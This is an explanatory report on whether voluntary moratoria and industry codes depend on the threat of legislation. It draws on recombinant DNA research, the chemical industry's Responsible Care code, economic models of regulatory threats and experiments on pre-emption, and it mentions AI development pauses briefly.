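# Do voluntary pauses depend on the threat of legislation? Evidence from science, industry and AI

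## What does it mean to say that a threatened law holds up a voluntary pause?

A voluntary pause, or moratorium, is a promise to stop an activity that the law still permits, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Scientists have made such promises about experiments they thought risky, and companies about products they could lawfully have kept selling. Courts usually will not enforce these promises, and anyone who keeps one may fall behind rivals who do not, which raises the question of why any of them hold. One common answer is that the people who promised expected legislators to act if they did not restrain themselves, and that their restraint weakens as that expectation fades.

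The claim that a threatened law holds up a voluntary pause has two parts. The first is that the threat led people to promise the pause, and the second is that the continuing threat made them keep that promise. Writers often don't distinguish between the two, but either can be true without the other.

If a threat produces a promise and then goes away, something else must explain what happens later. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) reports something close to this in European environmental policy. Industry took up self-regulation because it feared government action, but once it had headed off the legislation, the threat behind the agreements was weak. Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference in performance between the two sectors they studied to market incentives.

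A promise can also begin in conviction and last because of outside pressure. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history by Cook-Deegan commissioned for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, gives roughly this account of recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another): researchers held back at first out of real worry about biohazards, and soon also because they saw that a breach could make the public lose faith in them. The example fits only partly, because losing the public's faith is not the same as facing a bill in Congress.

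A threat may even harm self-regulation. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes an attempt by European transport firms to agree on a common shipping container. By May 1997 their committee had reached a preliminary agreement on the basic dimensions of two units, without any threat. In 2003 the European Commission hinted at coercive legislation if the industry did not settle on one standard. The industry believed the hint, and the process began to fail almost at once because, in Meyer's view, the threat opened a technical negotiation to political contest. The case involves a standard rather than a pause, and the agreement was only preliminary, so it is better evidence that self-regulation can start without a threat than that it can last without one.

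### What counts as a pause, and what counts as a threat

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Anyone setting one up has to say what it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds and when it ends. The people who adopt a voluntary pause are also the people it binds, and Herzog and Parson note that such a group often has only moral persuasion to enforce it. The end condition matters to the claim about threatened laws because a company that stops "until legislators set rules", rather than for a fixed period such as six months, has explicitly tied its promise to legislation.

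The label "moratorium" is not always used reliably. Cook-Deegan points out that it sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Herzog and Parson report that observers widely regard the European Union's long halt in approving genetically modified crops as a moratorium, although the EU's official position is that there never was one.

An industry code is a set of rules of conduct that companies in one trade write for themselves and agree to follow. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines a well-known example, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme of October 1989, which has ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. It specifies the procedures firms should have, but not the results they should achieve. Unlike a pause, a code like this has no end date and lets business continue. But there is the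 same question of why firms keep to it, and Herzog and Parson found the literature on moratoria "strikingly thin", so much of the evidence has to come from codes.

A regulatory threat, as the term is used here, is the perceived prospect that a binding rule will follow if those affected do not restrain themselves. A bill with no real chance of passing is therefore a threat if the industry thinks it will pass, but a minister's stern speech that nobody takes seriously is not. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026), a study of how governments press internet companies, uses a much wider definition. It includes any public or private word or act by which officials with regulatory power suggest that they want conduct to change, even if they name no consequence. *Self-Regulation by Associations* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) also uses a broad concept, the "shadow of hierarchy", which includes executive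 action and court rulings as well as legislation. The narrower definition is safer for testing the claim, because officials express wishes all the time and, on the widest definition, a threat would precede almost any promise.

A backstop is whatever makes breaking a voluntary promise costly or pointless. A law in prospect is one kind, and it is easy to confuse with others that work differently:

- A law in force leaves nothing to volunteer. Officials who warn of penalties under an existing rule are threatening enforcement, which Álvarez Ugarte also keeps apart from threats of regulation.
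- A funding condition binds only those who take the money.
- A lawsuit rests on duties that already exist, and usually comes after someone has suffered harm.
- Public anger can cost a company its customers with no bill in sight. Wetterberg (2007), in *Concept vs. Content*, describes how large clothing brands gradually adopted labour codes over a decade of consumer pressure aimed at them by name.

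### Other reasons a pause might hold

A pause may hold without a threatened law simply because it requires little sacrifice. Cook-Deegan compares a short halt in research to a motor race in which drivers "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and thinks a permanent speed limit would be far harder to bear. Restraint can even be profitable. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives the example of fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who cut their own catch limits and ended up with higher profits and a healthier fishery.

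Members of a voluntary programme may enforce it on each other. King and Lenox describe closed meetings of chemical company chief executives where a lagging firm was embarrassed by having its record revealed in front of the others. The trade association regarded such shaming as its most effective tool. It had few harsher ones, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. Peer pressure is a rival explanation to the threat of law, but a programme can use both. According to the Tuck article, effective programmes make up for the missing penalties by using pressure groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

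Reputation gives firms their own reason for restraint, and in some industries all firms share one reputation. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful firm in such an industry has good reason to want careless firms to take more care, but it is also tempted to free ride, meaning to benefit from other firms' restraint without restraining itself.

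Funders can require restraint as a condition of a grant. The risk of liability can also give firms a reason to promise restraint. King and Lenox note that a firm facing a claim for environmental damage can cite its membership of a code as evidence that it was not negligent. Some people also believe in the pause itself. Herzog and Parson allow that insiders may support one because they share the aim of limiting harm to society. They add that insiders without that concern may still support it if they think outsiders are alarmed enough to impose something worse. It is hard to tell the two groups apart from the outside.

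Rivals can also keep each other to a pause with no legislature involved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two leading powers, in which each keeps to the agreement only while it would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. In one worked example, voluntary cooperation can last nearly 19 months. The model concerns governments, which have no legislature above them, but companies watching a competitor might reason similarly.

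The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues instead that most corporate environmentalism is tied to regulatory policy, though cost savings and green consumers also matter. Its example is the aluminium company Alcoa, which decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. One of its executives explained in a speech that a law allocating emissions permits should take account of past progress, and Alcoa had already cut its emissions to 22.5% below their 1990 level. Alcoa's restraint anticipated a law but was hardly meant to prevent one, since the company wanted to shape the law it expected.

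A threatened law can explain a firm's restraint only if the firm kept its promise. King and Lenox warn that firms may adopt a code on paper without changing their conduct.

### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a threatened law brought about a promise, the threat should come first, and in Meyer's container case it did not. But dates can mislead. Companies sometimes act before any bill exists because they see one coming. Álvarez Ugarte cites an interpretation of this kind, in which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube apparently timed their shared database of terrorist content to make a feared regulation less likely. Many threats also never become public. He reviewed 92 events from 2021 in an American court case about government pressure on social media companies, and 67 were emails, calls or meetings that came to light because a judge ordered disclosure. So finding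 no public threat before a promise is weak evidence that there was none.

The next test is whether the people who promised to pause cited the threat themselves. *Trust in Science* quotes the biochemist Paul Berg, who led the call for a pause in recombinant DNA work, saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Such a statement is useful evidence, particularly from someone who might have preferred to talk only about conscience, but it is still a recollection. Statements from the time are better, and private ones are best, because a company has reason to tell the public that it acted on principle and to tell legislators that it acted in response to their concerns.

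Comparing people a rule covers with people it doesn't can also help show whether the rule caused a pause. American fetal research is a clear example, although the rule there was a funding ban rather than a threatened law. For most of the 23 years before Cook-Deegan wrote, the federal government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, and on fetuses where the risk was more than minimal. Federally funded scientists largely complied. Private centres supported by clinical fees and donations continued in vitro fertilisation research, which suggests that the funded scientists held back because of the money rather than a shared belief that the research was wrong. Privately funded laboratories did follow the federal recombinant DNA guidelines, although nothing obliged them to. Possible reasons include the threat of a law that would have covered private work, their own beliefs, and concern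 for their reputation. The comparison is less clear when people a bill doesn't cover expect legislators to extend it to them later.

The best test of the claim that a continuing threat keeps a promise alive is what happens when the threat weakens. If the bill dies and the restraint stays as it was, the bill was probably not holding it up. If the restraint loosens soon after, the claim gains support, though new evidence that the activity is safe would also loosen it. The promise may also have weakened the threat, because voluntary action can make a law look unnecessary and legislators then lose interest. This is called pre-emption by self-regulation. *Pathogen Security* interprets the recombinant DNA case this way, saying that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the threat faded for reasons unrelated to the promisers'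 conduct, such as an election or a crowded legislative calendar.

### Scandals and famous cases

Even when the timing fits, a threatened law may not have caused a voluntary promise, because one scandal can produce both. In 1984, the chemical accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes how every firm in the industry then faced financial losses, more regulation and action by stakeholders at once. The industry's voluntary code, Responsible Care, followed. Public anger could have produced the code even without the prospect of regulation. Separating the two causes requires cases of public anger without a threatened law, such as a bill that fails while the public is still furious, or a country where the scandal was just as big but no bill appeared.

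The other difficulty is that the best-known cases may not be typical. Herzog and Parson examined twelve moratoria, while no earlier study had drawn on more than two. They chose moratoria that had taken effect, had attracted significant American or international debate, and had been adequately covered by other scholars. Those criteria are sensible for learning how moratoria work, but they exclude threats that produced no promise, as well as promises that people quietly made and then kept or dropped without a legislator hearing of them. Activities that draw wide debate also tend to draw bills, so many famous pauses will have coincided with a threatened law even if the threat had no effect. Recombinant DNA research, facial recognition sales, advertising codes and AI companies' promises to pause or slow down are all well known too, so the link between threat and restraint may look stronger among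 them than it is among voluntary promises in general.

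## How can a law that does not exist change what a company does?

A company that expects a law can weigh the cost of restraining itself against the cost of the law and how much restraint would reduce the risk of it. Most of the theory comes from economists who study pollution, because governments and polluters have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements since the early 1990s, many of them under the threat of a tax or a quota. The same reasoning applies to a pause, with a few changes.

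Let c be what restraint costs the company and L what the law would cost it. Let p0 be the chance of the law if the company does nothing, and p1 the chance if it restrains itself. Doing nothing costs p0 × L on average, while restraint costs c + p1 × L. Restraint therefore pays if

(p0 − p1) × L > c

Suppose restraint costs a company 40, the law would cost it 100, and restraint cuts the chance of the law from 0.6 to 0.1. Restraint is then worthwhile, because it costs 40 and removes an expected loss of 50. If the chance of the law without restraint (p0) falls to 0.4, perhaps because the bill's sponsor has lost an election, restraint removes an expected loss of only 30. The company then does better to carry on with the activity, even though it is as risky as before and the bill's text is the same.

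Restraint pays only if it lowers the chance of a law enough to cover its own cost, so a threat can be too strong to work. A company facing a law that would cost it 100 might put the chance of that law at 0.9 if it does nothing and 0.8 if it restrains itself. Restraint that costs 40 would then save it only 10 on average. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. That can be right only if companies also believe that restraint would prevent the law.

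The formula includes the full cost of 40 even if the law passes anyway. This suits a pause, because sales lost during a pause do not come back. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) instead assumes that early pollution cuts count towards whatever the law later requires, so restraint is an extra cost only if the law fails to pass. That assumption lowers the expected cost of restraint in the example from 40 to 36, and makes restraint worthwhile slightly more often.

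### Bargaining under a threat

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) analyses the simplest case, with one company and one regulator. The two sides try to agree on how much pollution the company will cut. If they fail, a legislature imposes a cut with some probability. An agreement removes the threat, so p1 is zero. In the example above, a company facing a 0.6 chance of a law costing 100 would accept any agreement that cost it less than 60. The regulator would accept any agreement that it preferred to a 0.6 chance of the law.

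Segerson and Miceli show that with a single company there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. A higher probability of legislation generally produces a larger cut in pollution. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that would be best for society, though this is not guaranteed. The threat limits how much the company will concede, and the two sides bargain within that limit. A weak threat may therefore still produce an agreement, but one that requires little of the company.

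Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given. Two later models are attempts to explain why restraint would lower that probability, and so why p0 and p1 differ.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by voluntarily adopting some of the restraint it would require. Consumers who would benefit from stricter rules have to spend money to organise and lobby for them, so they will do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. If a law would be worth 100 to them and organising costs 30, a company that volunteers restraint worth slightly more than 70 leaves them with no reason to organise. The model borrows from the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market, but there the firm usually makes entry less rewarding by leaving the competitor worse off, whereas here companies make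 lobbying less rewarding by leaving consumers better off. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals.

The harder it is for the public to organise, the less restraint companies need to offer. But the public may still benefit. Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, report that firms earn higher profits and that overall welfare may rise too, since consumers save what they would have spent on lobbying.

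Fleckinger and Glachant look at the official who has to get the bill passed. Preparing evidence and persuading legislators takes effort, and more effort makes the bill more likely to pass. The official stops when a further increase in that likelihood no longer justifies the effort. If, to use invented numbers, the official values the law at 60 and securing a probability p of passage takes effort equivalent to 50 × p² on the same scale, the official's best choice is p = 0.6. If the company has already volunteered restraint that the official values at 50, the law would add only 10, and the best choice falls to 0.1. The official then has less reason to pursue the bill, even without having made a deal or promised anything.

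This is pre-emption by self-regulation, and Fleckinger and Glachant find that it can leave the public worse off. If the official would otherwise have negotiated an agreement, a company that restrains itself early weakens the threat behind the negotiation and gets a milder agreement. It has a reason to do this only when the negotiator is tough. If the only alternative to early restraint is a law, the company always restrains itself early in their model, and the public benefits.

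These results depend on the official being able to affect whether the law passes. In a variant where the official can affect only how strict the law is, a company gains nothing from restraint below a certain level, because it doesn't change the law, while restraint above that level stops the law altogether.

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that restraint reduces the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. So p1 can be well below p0 even when the restraint falls far short of what a law would have required.

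### Making the threat believable

If a legislator threatens a company with a law and the company refuses to change, passing the law still takes time and votes, and it may no longer seem worth the effort. A company that foresees this will ignore the threat.

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) treats such threats as a game between legislators and the firms they want to influence, and illustrates it with ten case studies. In Halfteck's definition, a legislative threat has two parts. The legislator will pass an adverse law if the firm doesn't change its conduct, and will drop the law if it does. These parts correspond to p0 and p1, and the firm has to believe both. Halfteck argues that a legislator's prior commitment, reputation for carrying out threats, or emotion can make a threat credible. Emotion can do this because an angry legislator may push through a bill that a calculating one would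 drop.

Halfteck distinguishes between explicit threats, implicit threats and anticipatory threats, where firms respond to a law they see coming. Álvarez Ugarte adds that formal steps such as hearings or inquiries suggest a stronger commitment to regulate than words alone, so they should have more effect. But words were enough when the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission pressed broadcasters to keep an early-evening "Family Hour" suitable for children. The broadcasters quickly complied, although he testified that he had only been offering some thoughts. They already depended on the commission, so an industry that no agency yet regulates may not respond the same way.

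Halfteck thinks legislators should not govern by threatening legislation at all. A threat lets a legislator change policy without winning a majority, risking a presidential veto or facing review by the courts, and he argues that in the long run the damage to democratic government outweighs any gain in efficiency. Álvarez Ugarte sees such pressure as a normal part of making rules in a democracy and would deal with abuses by making these communications more transparent.

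### Several companies and one threat

Laws usually cover a whole industry, so restraint by one company lowers the risk for every company in it. Suppose five companies have the same costs as before, and each one's restraint lowers the chance of the law by 0.1. If all five restrain themselves, the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and each bears 40 for restraint and an expected 10 for the law, a total of 50. If none of them does, each bears an expected 60, so all five prefer joint restraint to no restraint.

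But a company that defects while the other four hold back saves 40 and raises the chance of the law by only 0.1, which costs it 10. Its total cost falls from 50 to 20. The same calculation applies to each remaining company, until all five have defected and are back at 60. This free riding would undo the promise even though the threat is as strong as it was for the single company.

Now suppose legislators treat any breach as the end of the arrangement, so one defection returns the chance of the law to 0.6. The defector still saves 40 but now loses 50, so it does better to keep its promise.

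| Expected cost to each company | Each company's restraint lowers the chance by 0.1 | Any breach restores the full threat |
|---|---|---|
| All five restrain themselves | 50 | 50 |
| One defects: the defector | 20 | 60 |
| One defects: each of the other four | 60 | 100 |
| None restrains itself | 60 | 60 |

The single-breach threat also gives companies more reason to police each other. A defection costs each of the other four 50 instead of 10, which would make it more worthwhile to shame laggards, as chemical company executives did. But if nobody else is restraining itself, a company that starts alone pays 40 and still faces the full threat, so general inaction is also stable unless somebody gets all five to move together.

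The threat may also be hard to believe. When four out of five companies are behaving well, a law would achieve less than it would have at the start, so by Fleckinger and Glachant's reasoning an official has less reason to fight for it. Punishing four compliant companies for what a fifth did would also be politically unattractive. The threat is more plausible when one breach could do great harm or cause a public outcry. The experiments on voluntary programmes offer a little evidence for it, since the programmes affected demand for regulation most when every company in the industry joined, which suggests that the last company's restraint may matter more than the first's.

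Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example in which the threat of a tax still works when one firm free rides. Two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will tax them at $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps $96. If one firm refuses, the other has to cut to 6 to reach the target. That leaves it with $84, which is still more than it would keep under the tax, while the free rider keeps $100.

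Joint restraint does not last here, because either firm would rather have $100 than $96. But the agreement survives, because the firm left doing all the work would still rather have $84 than $64. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would keep only $36, the same as it would under the tax, so it is also possible that neither firm takes part.

Dawson and Segerson extend this to any number of identical firms. Unless nobody joins, the only agreement that holds has the smallest number of members for which membership still beats the tax. Each member stays because the agreement would fail if it left. Any larger group loses members until it reaches that size. The industry as a whole is better off than under the tax, but the same reduction costs society more because a few firms make all the cuts.

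Pauses depend more than pollution agreements do on every important company taking part. A firm can cut its pollution further to make up for a rival that won't cut its own, but a company that has already stopped selling a product can usually do no more. If customers can buy the product from the one seller that carries on, the others' restraint may achieve very little, and legislators may see no reason to reward it.

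The examples so far also ignore differences between companies. Segerson and Miceli find that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that when several firms negotiate with a regulator, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control largely determines the result. If this applies to pauses, a threat of legislation that would persuade most companies in an industry may still fail because one has more to lose from stopping.

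Regulators who cannot identify an offender can sometimes threaten the whole group. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) studies pollution from scattered sources, where the authority threatens a tax based on total pollution if voluntary efforts miss the target. A secret breach of a research pause would be similarly hard to trace, but there may also be no overall measurement to show that anyone has cheated.

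### Companies that want the law

Everything so far assumes that the company would rather not have the law and holds back to prevent it, which makes its restraint a deterrent effect. But some companies ask for laws, as Alcoa did with climate legislation. For such a company L is negative because the law would be a gain, so restraint that makes the law less likely can never meet the condition above.

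A company like this may still pause because it expects a law. Suppose it thinks its product may do harm, and stopping sales is worth 25 to it for that reason. While it stops alone, it loses 10 a year to rivals who carry on. If it expects a law to bind those rivals in two years, stopping costs 20 and is worthwhile. If the law slips to four years away, the cost rises to 40 and the company has reason to resume sales. The bridging effect is that an expected law makes restraint bearable by limiting how long the company has to hold back alone. If the law fails to come, the company loses the assurance that its rivals will be bound too.

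A company may want a law out of self-interest. In *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review of a book on how politicians extract money from business, Sidak recalls several Chicago economists' argument that regulation served the regulated firms by organising a cartel for them. A company that already meets a high standard may also like a law that forces its rivals to pay to meet it.

Restraint should weaken when a law becomes less likely under either effect, so that observation alone cannot separate them. Other evidence can:

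- A company that is deterred should lobby against the bill, or at least hope that it dies. A company that is bridging should want it to pass.
- If the law becomes almost certain, deterrence gives out, because restraint can no longer prevent anything. Bridging becomes easier.
- Deterrence works even if the bill covers only the company making the promise. Bridging needs a bill that covers its rivals.

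Some companies praise regulation in general but oppose every specific proposal. Both effects may also apply to the same company, if it fears a strict bill and wants a mild one to pass instead.

### After the promise

The condition explains why a company would make a promise, but whether the company keeps it depends on different numbers. Now p0 is the chance of a law if the company breaks its promise today, which may be lower than when it made the promise. Legislators may have moved on, partly because the promise satisfied them. If a breach would raise the chance of a law from 0.1 to only 0.3, resuming adds 20 to the company's expected loss, while continuing the pause costs 40.

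The cost of restraint also changes. Suppose the company has already spent 30 of the original 40 on redesigning a product or retraining staff. It cannot recover that money, and keeping the promise now costs only 10 more, so the weakened threat is enough to make the company keep it. Such sunk costs can make restraint outlast the threat that produced it. They help sustain industry codes more than pauses, because the main cost of a pause is the business a company gives up, and it gives up more every month.

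Habit also helps keep a voluntary rule in place. Staff get used to it, customers come to expect it, and managers have to justify ending it rather than adopting it. None of the models above includes habit. In them, a company recalculates from scratch each time, which real companies rarely do.

Delay weakens a threat, because a cost some years away counts for less than a cost today. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, includes this effect in a model where no court can enforce the agreement. If the company breaks the agreement, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, which will take effect later. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, an expected loss of 50 is worth about 41 today if it is two years away and about 38 if it is three years away. If restraint costs 40, the company will keep the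 agreement when the loss is two years away but break it when the loss is three years away.

A company may sign an agreement that it never intends to keep, just to postpone the law. In one version of Glachant's model, the regulator does not know how heavily the company discounts the future, so it cannot tell in advance whether the company intends to comply. A company that can get a law weakened by lobbying has less to fear from breaking its promise, but lobbying costs money, and avoiding that expense is another reason to comply.

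Uncertainty can strengthen or weaken restraint. The chances in the condition are guesses, and two companies looking at the same bill may guess differently. A company that dislikes risk might pay more than 50 to avoid an expected loss of 50, which makes a settled agreement attractive, while a company that thinks legislators are bluffing will pay nothing.

Finally, both the promise to pause and the threat of legislation may have time limits. A company can estimate the cost of a six-month pause in advance, and a fairly weak threat may be enough to make it agree. It can't put a limit on the cost of a pause that lasts "until legislators act". A bill lapses if the US Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term, and its supporters then have to start again.

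## What do measured studies show about threats and self-regulation?

Economic models predict that companies restrain themselves more when a law looks more likely. Researchers have tested this mostly on pollution, because governments collect pollution data from thousands of factories. The threat of a law is harder to measure because it depends on what managers expect, so researchers have to use something observable that should rise and fall with it.

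Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of legislation. In their model, the threat is greater where the public can organise easily, as it can in a state where many people already belong to such a group. They compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher.

Membership may affect companies in other ways, though. People who join conservation groups also buy products, work in factories, bring lawsuits and complain to newspapers, so a manager might cut pollution to placate them without thinking about a law. A better test would compare states where such groups were equally strong but only some legislatures were willing to act. The existing comparison also measures only pollution, which a factory can cut without promising anything. The result is therefore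 evidence that threats produce restraint, but it can't show whether they make companies keep a promise.

Industry codes are closer to promises. A firm can get much of the benefit of a trade association's lobbying without joining, so an association that burdens its members with rules risks losing them. Nash points out that American trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. We would expect this pattern if codes were a response to threatened laws. But an industry that the government distrusts has usually lost the public's trust too, so the pattern doesn't show whose distrust mattered.

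Case studies can reveal more about motive because they trace what officials and companies did and in what order. Héritier and Eckert followed the European plastics and paper industries. In both, fear of legislation prompted self-regulation, and oversight was weak once the industries had averted legislation. One industry then performed better than the other, which the threat can't easily explain because it had faded for both. The study covers only two cases, and industry regulated itself in both, so it doesn't show how often threats fail to produce self-regulation.

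### A code without penalties

King and Lenox provide the most detailed evidence on what firms do after joining a voluntary code. They tested whether members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used reports that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996 on their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

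Because some chemicals are more harmful than others, King and Lenox weighted each facility's releases by the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted total with the total expected for a facility of its size, in its part of the industry, in that year.

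Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. They also tended to be larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. These firms have the most to lose when the whole industry has a bad reputation. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their sector.

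The code may not have caused the slower improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on firms that joined or left after the programme began, and there were few of those. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, so they would have been cleaner than they looked in 1990 and had fewer easy cuts left to make. King and Lenox therefore warn against saying firmly that membership made firms worse. They are more confident that membership did not make firms improve faster. That conclusion applies only to toxic emissions, while the code also covers matters such as emergency planning and workers' safety.

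The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the code began, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the code drew outsiders' attention to the firms that had not signed it. If so, signing partly shielded members from public pressure, which worked best on non-members.

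Responsible Care had almost no way to counter this temptation. Its trade association could expel a firm but had never done so for failing to meet the code, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox did not measure the threat of legislation, so their results can't show whether a stronger threat would have made members try harder. The results do show that a code can begin under heavy outside pressure, attract the firms most exposed to it, and still not change how quickly those firms clean up.

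King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also set standards for its members. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The comparison is suggestive, but there were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms and they competed less, and either difference would make self-regulation easier. The commission could also already close a plant under existing law, whereas a bill that might pass next year gives a regulator no such power.

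By 2002 the chemical industry had moved some way in the same direction, replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, the Duke Chronicle reported. King, writing for Tuck School of Business, says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He also thinks a successful programme needs clear and impartial checks on compliance.

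### Inspections and explicit threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested what makes companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They used data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had promised the EPA that they would police their own compliance, and the study examined which of those improved. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

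The facilities that had promised under explicit threat were not the most reliable, which counts against the idea that threats make companies keep their promises. Short and Toffel suggest that threats can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who sees self-policing as the right thing to do may come to see it as a concession to the EPA, and do as little of it as possible.

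A simpler explanation is that the threat changed who promised. For example, if 30 of 100 facilities would police themselves without a threat, only those 30 would promise when there was none, and nearly all would keep their word. An explicit threat might bring in another 50, of which 20 follow through. The threat would then raise the number of facilities that police themselves from 30 to 50, even though the share of promises kept would fall from almost 100% to about 60%. Short and Toffel's result about poor compliers shows that facilities differed in how likely they were to follow through, but not how much of the gap comes from who made the promise.

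The result for close surveillance fits the theory more easily. Inspections make breaches more likely to be discovered, and inspecting competitors too reduces the fear that rivals are gaining by cheating. Regulators don't choose facilities to inspect at random, and they have good reason to visit the worst ones most often. That would tend to make inspections look less effective than they are, so it is unlikely to explain why closely watched facilities did better.

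Surveillance and explicit threats can be partly separated in the data, because a heavily inspected facility may have volunteered its promise and a rarely inspected one may have promised after a warning. But an inspection by an agency that can impose fines is also an implicit threat, so Short and Toffel's comparison is better understood as one between two ways of applying pressure. An explicit threat is meant to get a promise from the company, and it may lapse once the company has made one. Inspections continue afterwards and are aimed at what the company does.

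To separate the effect of being watched from the fear of punishment, a researcher would need inspectors with no power to punish, or penalties with nobody looking for breaches. The chemical industry roughly fits the first case. Firms had to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, so outsiders could find out how much a plant emitted, but nobody was using the figures to enforce the code. King and Lenox describe the industry as one of the most closely measured in the country, yet members did no better than non-members.

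The threats in Short and Toffel's study were also threats to enforce an existing law. When a company voluntarily pauses something lawful, no agency has a duty to inspect it. The company has to guess whether legislators would find out about a breach and care enough to pass a law. Monitoring best predicted compliance in the study, and a voluntary pause is likely to lack it unless the company accepts outside checks or its customers can see for themselves whether it has resumed.

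### When the promise satisfies the public

The weak oversight in Europe is consistent with self-regulation pre-empting government rules. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested for this effect with experiments. Voters, activists and officials were asked whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers then described something companies might do voluntarily and asked about the strict rules again.

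The voluntary programmes varied in how much they required and how many companies took part. In the packaging example, companies might promise containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and all or half of them might join. Malhotra (2019), in a summary for general readers, reports that the number of companies mattered more than how much the programme required.

Malhotra also reports simulations based on the experiments. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without any self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry adopted an undemanding programme, and 4% when it adopted a demanding one. He concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means looking more environmentally responsible than one is.

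On these figures, a company has little reason to promise more than the minimum. If we generously treat the simulated percentages as the actual chances of a law, and the law would cost a company 100, the undemanding programme would cut its expected loss from 68 to 16, a saving of 52. The demanding programme would save it 64, so the company should choose that one only if the additional restraint costs less than 12. A threat of legislation may be strong enough to bring every company into a programme and still have little influence on what the programme requires.

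The threat of legislation may have even less influence on whether companies comply with a voluntary code than on whether they join it. If people respond mainly to how many companies have joined, a company can do less than it promised and lose little political protection as long as it remains a member. Responsible Care may be an example, since firms that joined the code improved no faster than firms outside it.

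The experiments also help explain how a promise can remove the threat of legislation that prompted it. Once the whole industry has promised to act, much of the support for a law disappears, and legislators have less to gain from pursuing one. A company considering breaking the promise would care most about how quickly that support would return. People would have to notice the breach and care enough to demand a law again, and someone would have to revive the bill.

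Malhotra, Monin and Tomz measured how far support for regulation fell after a promise, but not how far it would recover after a breach. They found that programmes joined by half the industry reduced the chance of a pro-regulation victory only slightly, so if half the members of a complete programme left, most of the demand for a law might come back. But this doesn't show what would happen if one company alone broke a pause, which is what a company considering a breach would want to know. People may also react more angrily when an industry abandons a promise than when half of it never made one.

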